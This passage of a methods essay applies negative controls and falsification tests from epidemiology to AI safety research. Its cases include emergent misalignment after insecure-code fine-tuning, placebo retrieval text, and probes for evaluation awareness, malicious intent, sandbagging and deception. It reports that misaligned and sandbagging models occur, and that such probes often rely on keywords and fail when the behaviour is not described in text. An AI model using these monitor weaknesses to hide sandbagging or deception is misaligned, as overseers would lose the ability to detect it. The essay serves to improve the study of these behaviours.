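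The researchers also adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records, which moved every estimate further from 1. The records evidently lacked information about the kind of frailty that mattered. Adjusting for whichever surface features someone measured, such as word overlap and length, could fail in the same way.

Deaths after the season are a weaker control. If the vaccine prevented serious infections in winter, some of the people it protected might still be healthier in spring, which would violate the first condition.

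### Translating the conditions to fine-tuning

In a fine-tuning experiment, the exposure is the harmful property of the training data. A negative-control exposure is a training set with the same words and format but without that property. Format is part of the treatment along with the harmful property, rather than a confounder, so the researcher can remove the harmful property and keep the rest. This makes the control closer to the original laboratory version than to the epidemiological one. A negative-control outcome is a feature of the test responses that the training data's format could change but the harmful property could not.

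For the insecure-code experiment, the obvious negative-control exposure is secure code written for the same requests. The first condition seems to hold, because a correct function for copying a file contains nothing that would teach a model to harm people. The second holds fairly well. The requests are identical and the answers are also in Python, so any change caused by training on coding requests should appear in both models. But the match is imperfect because secure code often needs extra checks, which make it longer. If short, careless-looking answers had an effect of their own, the secure-code model would not show it.

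A possible negative-control outcome is how often each model answers an everyday question, such as what to name a cat, in Python. The first condition is plausible because security holes in the training code shouldn't make a model more likely to discuss cats in code. The second condition is satisfied because a habit of writing code could also raise the misalignment score, since a judge may give a low mark to a model that answers a plea for help with a function. If the insecure-code model answered the cat question in Python much more often than the secure-code model, the two datasets would probably differ in some surface feature that the researchers had missed.

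Factual accuracy fails the first condition for a negative-control outcome, because giving false answers may be part of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues note that emergently misaligned models had become less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Refusals fail the same condition, because a drop in refusals could be a side effect of fine-tuning or a direct result of the harmful content.

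### Controls in the insecure-code study

As controls, Betley and colleagues used secure code and an "educational" dataset in which users ask for insecure code for purposes such as teaching. Together, they test whether the requests alone or the answers alone are enough to cause misalignment. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues reported that, of all the datasets they tried, only insecure code and the "evil numbers" did.

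The team suggested that the educational data was harmless because someone who writes insecure code on request need not have bad intentions. On this explanation, the harmful property is the apparent bad intent, and the educational dataset is a valid control because it removes that intent. If the harmful property were the security holes, the dataset would fail the first condition because it still contains them. Whether a control is valid therefore depends on the hypothesis it is meant to test.

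The same researchers later compared training on secure and insecure code in base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. They varied how the training data labelled the two speakers. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Speakers labelled "User_1" and "User_2" | Speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

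Changing the labels added 1 point after training on secure code and almost 53 points after training on insecure code. The labels are a surface feature, but they also carry meaning, since "Assistant" identifies whose behaviour the examples describe. The secure-code control shows that neither the label nor practice at coding is enough by itself to produce the larger increase, which testing only the insecure-code models could not have shown.

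*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used controls of this kind on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they built a control with the same prompts but harmless answers. They needed these controls because many of their 3,202 test items, unlike the neutral questions in the original study, are designed to provoke a particular kind of harm and might get harmful answers from any fine-tuned model. Models fine-tuned on the controls scored near zero, so the test prompts alone do not explain the results.

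The controls have two limitations. First, the harmful and harmless answers may differ in tone or length as well as in harm, and matching the prompts cannot correct for that. Second, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. They used the same random seed for a harmful model and its control, which they argue rules out training randomness as the source of a difference, but results from one seed cannot show how much the difference would vary with another.

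### Retesting the educational control

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original educational dataset seven times and asked the usual eight questions. The models gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original study. The researchers then wrapped each question in text resembling the training requests. In this text, the user claimed to be preparing class materials, and the text ended with a note that the answer would not intentionally contain errors and was for legitimate purposes only. With this wrapper, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, and the rate was much higher for some questions. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapper, so the wrapper does not cause misalignment by itself.

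The original test missed this because its prompts did not mention a class or a legitimate purpose. Every request in the educational training set included such an explanation, so the model could learn to tie its bad behaviour to that explanation. Requests in the insecure dataset had none. The two datasets therefore differed in a surface feature as well as in intent, and the plain test questions were less similar to the educational model's training data than to the insecure model's, which violates the second condition.

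The first condition may also have failed if GPT-4.1 learned something harmful from writing insecure code even when the user had a good reason to ask for it. The retest cannot distinguish this from the model learning to distrust users who insist that their purposes are legitimate. In GPT-4o, however, the wrapper produced only 0.3% misaligned answers and a template resembling code produced 0.4%, so the original control still looks sound for the model that gave the best-known results.

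A fairer comparison would test every model with plain prompts and with the cues from each training set. Dubiński and colleagues did part of this by testing the secure-code models with the educational wrapper. In a less well-matched experiment on inoculation prompting, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil, then found misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Models trained on secure code did not give such answers, but their training examples had no system prompt, so the two groups differed in more than their code. Training on secure code with the same "malicious" prompt would have isolated the effect of the code.

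### Harmless training that scores as misaligned

Control models sometimes misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control as "a graded quantity, not a floor" and warns that controls are not always clean.

An independent researcher set out to build a conditionally misaligned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The control was a second copy, fine-tuned only on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. When tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", this copy gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time. Without that sentence the rate was 2.1%, and before fine-tuning the model gave no misaligned answers in either condition. Two more training runs had similar results. Qwen's software adds the default prompt whenever a user supplies none, so the sentence had accidentally been in every training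 example and in the test that the researcher had thought was neutral.

This control may have violated both conditions. Some of the older messages were not harmless, so the training data could have contained a little of the property it was supposed to lack. The accidental sentence also gave the model a cue. Part of the gap came from the scoring. The sentence made more answers incoherent, and the usual method discards incoherent answers before calculating the rate. Counting every answer reduced the gap from 2.9 points to 1.7.

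Judges can also mislabel a change of style as misalignment. A student team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including fiction and database queries, and scored the resulting models with the standard judge. Many of the answers the judge marked as misaligned were just out of place. The fiction model answered a safety question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and the database model replied to users with queries. The team then described each training set to the judge and told it to ignore behaviour carried over directly from the training data. Misalignment rates fell, but a little misalignment remained after training on fiction and finance.

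A harmless dataset in the same style measures how often the judge raises a false alarm. Describing the dataset to the judge instead is less reliable, because the judge may then pass harmful answers.

### Placebo text in a prompt

Negative controls can also test whether a model uses the content of its prompt. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, studied a system that retrieves text from a knowledge base and adds it to the prompt. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 57 questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 5. To find out which part of the retrieved text helped, O'Hare compared five versions:

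- the true text that the system had retrieved;
- a shuffled version, with the same sentences in a different order;
- a masked version, which replaced the titles of the main retrieved concepts with labels such as "Entity-1";
- irrelevant text that the system had retrieved for a different question;
- "fluent noise", made up of random sections from the knowledge base and matched to the true text in length.

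The table shows how much each version raised the average grade compared with no added text, and what share of the key names (the titles of the main concepts and the question's topic) appeared in the text.

| Text in the prompt | Gain over no text | Share of key names present |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.81 | 86% |
| Shuffled | +0.75 | 86% |
| Masked | +0.75 | 18% |
| Irrelevant | +0.63 | 29% |
| Fluent noise | +0.60 | 17% |

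After a correction for multiple comparisons, all five gains remained statistically significant, but none of the differences between the true text and the other versions did. Most of the 0.81 gain appeared even when the text came from the wrong part of the knowledge base. Without the placebo texts, that gain would have looked like good evidence that the model was using the retrieved knowledge.

The irrelevant text was not a perfect placebo, because it contained 29% of the key names by coincidence. As a rough check, if the gain were proportional to the share of key names, the irrelevant text would have produced a gain of about 0.27 and the fluent noise about 0.16. Both produced gains of at least 0.60, so the leaked names probably explain only a small part of the placebo effect. The answers without added text are a bigger problem, because they came from an earlier run with different output length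 limits. That difference could account for part of every gain in the table, but it doesn't affect comparisons among the five versions.

O'Hare does not conclude that content is irrelevant. The true text beat the irrelevant text by 0.15 points on the questions graded for both, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.45, so a sizeable benefit is still possible. On the 24 most obscure questions its advantage was 0.61 points, while on the other questions it did slightly worse. Neither result was significant after correction. The masked version is also hard to interpret, because the question usually names its subject and may restore what the masking removed.

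These controls changed the prompt without fine-tuning, but researchers could alter a training set in similar ways. Shuffling the lines of the insecure code, for instance, would keep its vocabulary and length but destroy most of the functions along with their security holes. If a model trained on the shuffled code still became misaligned, the holes could not be necessary for misalignment. O'Hare's shuffled text does not allow a comparable test, because moving whole sentences leaves the facts inside them intact.

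### What a null control shows

A null result means that the control showed no effect. It is reassuring only if the test could have detected one. Suppose a control model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time. The chance that a sample of 100 answers contains none is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

so about one such test in eight would make the control look perfectly clean. Even a true rate of 3% would go unnoticed about 5% of the time. Collecting 800 answers helps less than it seems if they are 100 answers to each of the same eight questions. Misalignment often appears on only one or two questions, and a different set of eight might have included more of them.

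Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that a large sample does not completely solve the problem, because a bias too small to detect in the control may be much larger in the main comparison. Researchers therefore cannot prove that a control is null, and to rule out a meaningful bias they have to consider how the bias in the control relates to the bias in the main comparison.

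Bias that the control only partly shares is harder to notice than low power. For example, a model might give misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on bad medical advice, with 8 of those 20 points coming from the blunt, confident tone of the training answers. The control dataset has the same questions with good advice, but its answers are cautious and heavily qualified. The control model scores 0%, so the researchers attribute all 20 points to harmful content. They miss the effect of tone because the control matched only the questions, which had no effect. A control with equally blunt but correct answers would have revealed the 8 points.

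Two biases can also cancel out. Fine-tuning might undo some of a model's safety training while the careful answers in the control dataset make it behave better. The control model's rate of bad behavior could then stay the same even though fine-tuning had a considerable effect.

Bots and colleagues point out that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that make effects look smaller. If a judge misses harmful answers whenever they contain code, both the harmful model and its control will score near zero, and the control will appear to work well. A *positive control*, for which an effect should certainly appear, can expose this error. Domingues and colleagues use one when a training set directly teaches a behaviour in their benchmark, and they report that behaviour separately. If its score failed to rise, the evaluation would be at fault.

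The guidance also recommends deciding in advance what will count as a null result, and ranking the controls by how well they meet the conditions. Otherwise, a team whose secure-code control gave a null result and whose educational control did not could choose whichever suited its argument. Ranking needs fewer controls than calibration, which uses dozens to estimate how wrong a method typically is.

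### What subtraction assumes

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are misaligned after harmful training and 6% after the matching control training, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Subtracting the control rate gives an estimate of 14 percentage points for the effect of the harmful property. The table shows how that estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Misalignment due to the harmful property |
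|---|---|
| Surface features add 6 points in both models | 14 points |
| Surface features add 12 points after harmful training and 6 after control training | 8 points |
| Surface features add 2 points in both models, and the other 4 in the control come from leftover harmful content | 18 points |
| Either cause can independently make an answer misaligned | 14.9% if it acted alone |

The last row allows for answers in which both causes are at work. If $h$ is the rate that the harmful property would produce by itself, then

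$$0.20=1-(1-0.06)(1-h),\qquad h=1-\frac{0.80}{0.94}\approx 0.149$$

This makes little difference. The assumption of equal bias matters much more, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold regard it as probably unrealistic in general. It is also doubtful in fine-tuning because harmful content and format can interact, as they did with the "User" and "Assistant" labels. Subtracting the secure-code rate gives 4 points under one pair of labels and 55.6 under the other. Each figure can be correct for its own format, but neither is the effect of insecure code in general.

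Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 independent answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference is about 5 to 23 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

The influenza figures show how badly the assumption of equal bias can fail with real data. Because these are risk ratios, we correct for bias by dividing rather than subtracting. Dividing the ratio for deaths during the season by the ratio before it gives 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Using the ratio after the season gives 0.56/0.74, or 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The bias seems to have faded over time. If it faded at a steady proportional rate, and the season fell halfway between the other two periods, it would be $\sqrt{0.39\times 0.74}\approx 0.54$ during the season, which leaves a ratio of 1.04 and almost no effect. The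 conclusion depends on how the bias changed over time, which we can't determine from the controls.

The third row's assumption, about leftover harmful content, has a parallel in studies of smoking during pregnancy. Researchers often compare the effect of a mother's smoking on her child with the apparent effect of the father's smoking, which should mostly reflect the family's circumstances. But smokers tend to have partners who smoke. Madley-Dowd, Rai and colleagues (2020), in *Simulations and directed acyclic graphs explained why assortative mating biases the prenatal...*, simulated how this affects the comparison. In their most extreme case, 74% of fathers who smoked had a partner who smoked, compared with 3% of fathers who did not. If the mother's smoking changes the outcome by 5 units and the father's has no effect, the father's smoking will still appear to change it by about 3.5 units,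 and subtracting that from the mother's effect gives 1.5 units instead of 5.

A control training set can go wrong in the same way if it still contains some of the harmful property. This could happen if a misaligned model writes the supposedly harmless answers, since models can pick up traits from innocent-looking text through subliminal learning. Madley-Dowd and colleagues remove the bias by including both parents in one regression. With training data, researchers can do the equivalent by varying harmful content and format separately, as in a factorial design, and estimating both effects together.

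### Correcting bias with a pair of controls

With one control of each kind, researchers can estimate the size of the bias without assuming that it is equal in the two comparisons. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) covers methods for this, and *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* applies the idea to vaccines. Suppose the exposure is the activity of a supposed misalignment direction, the outcome is a harmful answer, and an unmeasured surface cue in the prompt affects both. The negative-control outcome could be an answer in the form of a list, which the cue encourages but the direction does not. The negative-control exposure could be the activity of a second direction that responds to the cue but has no effect on either kind of answer. First, the researchers compare prompts on which the main direction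 is equally active. When the second direction is active, harmful answers are 6 points more common and lists are 12 points more common. Only the cue can be responsible, so it must affect harmful answers half as much as it affects lists. Next, they compare prompts on which the second direction is equally active. When the main direction is active, harmful answers are 20 points more common and lists are 16 points more common. The cue explains all 16 points for lists and therefore half as many for harmful answers, which leaves

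$$20-\frac{6}{12}\times 16=12$$

points for the main direction.

The calculation works only if both controls are valid, the effects add linearly and the same cue causes all the associations. If a second cue encouraged harmful answers but not lists, the correction would not account for it. If the second direction barely responded to the cue, the estimate would be a ratio of two small, noisy numbers and could take almost any value. Bots and colleagues also cite a simulation in which corrections based on negative-control exposures became unreliable when either exposure was measured with error. This is a serious limitation for activation directions, which are at best approximate measures of the concepts they are named after.

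## Falsification tests for probes and internal directions

A direction that measures harmful intent should not predict something unrelated to intent just as well. Researchers can turn such expectations into falsification tests, which must find no effect if a study's assumptions hold. With probes and directions, much of the difficulty is working out what "no effect" would look like.

### Choosing the test in advance

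Prasad and Jena (2013), in *Prespecified Falsification End Points*, proposed such tests for studies of rare drug harms. Several studies had linked proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, to pneumonia. The drugs could cause it, since less acid may let bacteria grow. But people who take them may be less healthy in ways that medical records miss, or their doctors may be quicker to diagnose pneumonia. In either case, users should also appear to have higher rates of conditions that the drugs almost certainly don't cause. Users did have higher rates of several such conditions, including chest pain, urinary tract infections and osteoarthritis, which made the pneumonia claim much less credible. Similarly, researchers had reported that obesity and smoking spread through social networks, but others found apparent network effects for acne, headaches and even height.

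Prasad and Jena suggest naming three or four common conditions as falsification tests before the analysis. Suppose a study is biased, and each test independently has an even chance of detecting the bias. Three tests named in advance have a one in eight chance of all missing it. If a team runs ten tests, there is about a 95% chance that at least three will miss it, and the team can then report only those three. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this, because readers don't know about the other seven tests.

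Passing a test is weak evidence if a flawed study would probably have passed too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) uses this principle to test whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed when the second outcome was gender but not when it was race. A probe for harmful intent could be tested the same way, with prompt format as the second outcome. Coston notes that failing to pass is inconclusive. For example, if every harmful prompt in the data were free-form and every harmless one multiple choice, the probe would predict both labels equally well and could not pass, even if it did detect intent.

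Researchers also need to set the threshold for passing before they see the results. Noël describes breaking this rule while checking whether trends kept the same sign on fresh data. The original criterion was 75% agreement, and the result was 70%. After seeing that the strongest trends agreed more often, Noël switched to requiring 90% agreement among the strongest quarter, which turned a fail into a pass on the same data. The paper no longer relies on the new criterion.

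Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But many studies report the layer where AUROC is furthest from 0.5, so 0.5 is the wrong null for the reported score. Suppose a meaningless direction has AUROCs that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently across 30 layers. The most extreme layer will typically be about 0.11 away from 0.5. Neighbouring layers are similar in practice, which reduces this inflation but makes its size hard to guess, so researchers have to measure it.

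### Control tasks

A probe is itself a learner, so its accuracy may reflect what it memorised during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check this. For example, a probe for parts of speech might simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe for a control task: assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the whole text accordingly. If "walk" happens to become an adjective, it is an adjective everywhere. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this task, so a probe that does well must have memorised the words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

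$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one argument for keeping probes simple.

A probe can have low selectivity for reasons other than memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method tested, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and in this control task the word determines the label.

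High selectivity can also mislead, and this is the more serious problem for surface features. Many researchers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But shuffling breaks the label's connection with both format and meaning. Sahoo and colleagues tested a probe that distinguished three reasoning modes with 100% accuracy, but the examples of each mode came from a different benchmark. With shuffled labels, its accuracy should fall to about a third, so the probe would look highly selective even if it detected only the benchmark.

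A better control keeps the suspected surface feature connected to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that detected only position would do equally well on the shuffled and real labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

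Researchers could shuffle labels within each prompt format in the same way. In the reasoning-mode study, every problem from a benchmark has the same label, so shuffling within each benchmark would change nothing. Selectivity would be zero, which would warn researchers that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Random directions and untrained networks

A direction computed as the difference of two averages can memorise less than a trained probe can. The main worry is that almost any other direction would work as well. Steering and ablation experiments therefore need random directions of the same size as controls, even when researchers ablate one model's misalignment direction in another model.

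Random directions can also separate two sets of prompts surprisingly well. Noël explains why with a short calculation. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two sets, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations within each set, and $n$ the number of dimensions. A random direction of length one captures on average $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/n$ of the squared difference and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ of the variance, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. Dividing one by the other cancels $n$. If $s$ is the gap between the sets' average scores, measured in standard deviations, then

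$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two sets of prompts differ greatly in layout, $\delta$ is large and even an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference. For a test set of multiple-choice questions and ordinary user requests, the formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer, and random directions actually averaged 0.60.

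An untrained network provides a different baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper runs a similar test on BERT with randomly initialized weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

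An untrained network has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still maps different words to different vectors. A probe can therefore learn to separate "wonderful" from "dreadful" using little more than word identity. This makes an untrained network a useful baseline for testing whether vocabulary could explain a probe's accuracy.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations in the BERT example. Results that comfortably beat chance but not an untrained network are harder to deal with. *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probing and considerably reduced other effects. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers or use a partly trained model, depending on what they want to rule out.

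A probe that performs better on a trained network than on an untrained one may still not have found a deep cause. Training also teaches a model to recognise multiple-choice questions and code templates, so a probe that detects format could easily pass this test. *The Dead Salmons* adds that random baselines cannot help when several incompatible explanations fit the same model equally well.

### Building a null from many controls

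In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) use dozens of negative controls, because a single control gives only one estimate of what "no effect" looks like. They repeat the main analysis with each control outcome or exposure and fit a normal distribution to the results. This distribution, called the *empirical null*, replaces the usual assumption that estimates average zero when there is no true effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes one example, their use of ingrown nails as a control outcome in a comparison of two blood thinners.

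The formula in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines two kinds of uncertainty. If the control estimates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ after allowing for sampling error, and the estimate of interest is $\hat\beta$ with standard error $s$, the calibrated p-value for a positive effect is

$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\beta-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

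Suppose 40 meaningless directions have an average score of 0.12 with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.03$, and the direction of interest scores 0.17 with a standard error of $s = 0.01$. That score is 17 standard errors above zero, but compared with the empirical null, $p$ is about 0.06. Collecting more test prompts would hardly help, because it would reduce $s$ but not $\sigma$.

Calibration can remove the statistical significance of a whole set of results. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative-control outcomes, ten of which passed its strict significance threshold. The bias was small, with an average hazard ratio (a risk ratio that takes timing into account) of only 1.02, but the study was large enough to detect tiny differences. After calibration, none of the 22 controls or the eight skin diseases was significant.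 Schuemie and colleagues estimated that at least 54% of published findings with $p<0.05$ would lose significance after calibration.

Bots and colleagues report that the original study built its two empirical nulls from 37 and 67 controls, and that the method assumes bias is normally distributed. Researchers must also assume that the bias in the main comparison is like a random draw from the biases in the controls, but they don't have to show that each control shares the main comparison's bias, as they would with a single control.

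That assumption is doubtful for random vectors, because they have none of the biases that come from a researcher's choice of prompts. Directions built from the same prompts with scrambled labels are more similar to the real directions. Noël tested both controls on seven models. The real directions scored below the average random vector in six models, but below the average scrambled-label direction in only three.

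### Thirty-six descriptions of the same situation

Noël applied these controls to directions for evaluation awareness. Noël changed the prompts that define the direction, whereas the two-by-two study of evaluation awareness had changed the format of the prompts that a probe classified.

Noël used six introductions that told the model someone was evaluating it, for instance in a trial with human supervisors, and six that described ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gave 36 framings, all with the same task text. For each framing and model, Noël computed a direction by subtracting the average activation under the ordinary-use introduction from the average under the evaluation introduction. Each direction's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5, across all layers, on a public test set of 400 items.

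Two earlier studies had used scores of this kind to test whether larger models are more aware of being tested. One found that the score rises with model size, and the other found that it falls. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Noël found that the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framing. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative. The table shows three framings that share the same "evaluation" introduction.

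| "Ordinary use" introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Correlations over four points are often noise, and noise would also produce both signs. To test this, Noël split the test items in half 20 times and calculated each framing's trend in each half. The trends in the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the variation between framings was reproducible. The correlation with size also had both signs in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although positive trends were more common.

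The directions also differed between framings. Two directions built from the same framing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings had an average cosine of only 0.37. If each direction represented a general sense of being tested, changing the description of the test should not have changed the direction so much.

The test set had a separate problem because its "evaluation" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" items were real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to evaluation, and "write", "message" and "me" to deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. High scores on this test set are therefore weak evidence that a direction represents evaluation awareness.

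Noël then measured how well a direction with no relevant content would score. One of the earlier studies, by Archit Manek, had published the 204 prompt pairs used to compute its direction. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, which keeps the prompts and the method but destroys the direction's meaning. The code included two prompt layouts, with no record of which had produced the published results, so Noël tried both on four models. The meaningless directions scored on average between 70% and 116% of the published values. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the meaningless ones under the first layout, and two other models' scores were under the second, but no model met that threshold under both.

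This shows that these scores are poor evidence for evaluation awareness, not that models lack it, and Noël limits the conclusion to the measurement. A similar check on directions for refusing harmful requests suggests that the problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Across both concepts, only three of eleven model-concept pairs passed the two-standard-deviation test.

One of the published claims held up. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size across 15 models. Picking the best layer inflates scores by chance, but subtracting that inflation reduced the correlation only to 0.561, because the inflation hardly depended on model size. Noël could not run the stronger test with meaningless directions on these models, and the study's single framing remains a concern. Manek's claim that larger models represent evaluation at a different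 depth did not hold up. When Noël just resampled the test items, the best layer moved across a quarter of the network in a typical model and up to 83% of it in one.

### Why one framing is too few

Noël estimates how many framings a fair comparison between models would require with a *reliability* coefficient, the share of variation in the scores that reflects stable differences between models. With $k$ framings and $n$ sets of test items, it is

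$$\text{reliability}=\frac{M}{M+F/k+I/n+R/(kn)}$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $F$ and $I$ measure how much the models' ranking changes across framings and across test items, respectively, and $R$ is the remaining noise. In the Qwen2.5 models, reliability with one framing and one set of items was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because every item would share the same framing. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

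About nine framings would reach the conventional target of 0.80 if models differed as much as the published scores imply. Noël measured much smaller differences in the Qwen2.5 models, for which no number of framings would be enough without more test items. The measured differences were larger in the OLMo-2 models, for which ten framings would be enough. An analysis that treats the two introductions in each pair as separate sources of variation requires 56 "evaluation" introductions. Nine is therefore an optimistic minimum, and all of these estimates come from small groups of models. The case for using several framings is much stronger than the case for any particular number.

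### Removing the words

Another falsification test removes the words that a probe might depend on. A probe that detects intent should still work if the intent remains clear without them. *The Illusion of Intent* describes probes for malicious requests to AI agents as "sophisticated keyword counters". In its tests, removing the most predictive words reduced the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models.

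The probes clearly depended on those words, but an AUROC of 0.10 does not mean that the information had disappeared, because a probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. At 0.10, a probe ranks the harmless prompt above the malicious one in 90% of pairs, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the malicious prompts now score on average 1.8 standard deviations below the harmless ones.

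The edit must therefore have changed the two groups differently. For example, suppose malicious prompts average a score of 4 and harmless ones average 0. If deleting "exploit" and "password" lowers the malicious scores by 6 and leaves the harmless scores unchanged, the malicious average becomes −2. Some of that drop could come from losing the keywords, and some from the edit leaving prompts short or ungrammatical, unlike anything in the probe's training data. Removing the same number of neutral words from both groups would measure the effect of damaged text. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show whether the activations still distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

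*The Illusion of Intent* also uses pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids damaged text. Standard probes did poorly on these pairs too. In a small pilot study, training the probe on such pairs substantially improved its performance. This suggests that the poor results come at least partly from the usual training data, on which a probe can do well by relying on keywords.

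*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text often revealed the behaviour, for instance when a system prompt contained instructions for it or the model's written reasoning described it. Filtering out this text reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The researchers also trained models to show some of these behaviours without describing them. The probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on the original unfiltered data, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. A probe that has lost its signal should score about 0.5, so 0.51 is easier to interpret than a score below 0.10. But these models had also had extra training, which may have changed how they represent sandbagging. Whether the cause was the missing descriptions or the change of model, the probes failed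 in the situation where a developer would need them most.

### Deception probes and intent

Some probes have passed harder tests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of identical statements, where the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. Because the response text is the same, the probe cannot succeed by recognising words in the response. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the..." before the statement becomes true or false.

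Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different settings. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the subject and structure of the factual statements explained 2.5%. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar figures. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content.

The probes passed two falsification tests, one for the wording of the response and one for the topic of the training statements. But the system prompts still contained different words, and activations at later tokens carry information about earlier ones. A probe could therefore be detecting that the word "deceptive" appeared in the prompt. One way to check would be to tell the model that it is an honest person talking to a deceptive one, which would keep the word but change the model's assigned intent. The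 70.6% can also be read differently, since Noël treats a similar dependence on prompts as evidence against a general concept.

On other datasets, the standard probe scored 0.984 for explicitly requested lies but only 0.374 where models are pressured to lie about facts they know. In the second case it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies, so it failed as a general detector of deceptive intent. System prompts about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697, but the researchers chose the best prompts using the test data, so the figure is optimistic. When they chose a single probe using separate data, the average score across ten datasets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

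### Causal direction and nonsense words

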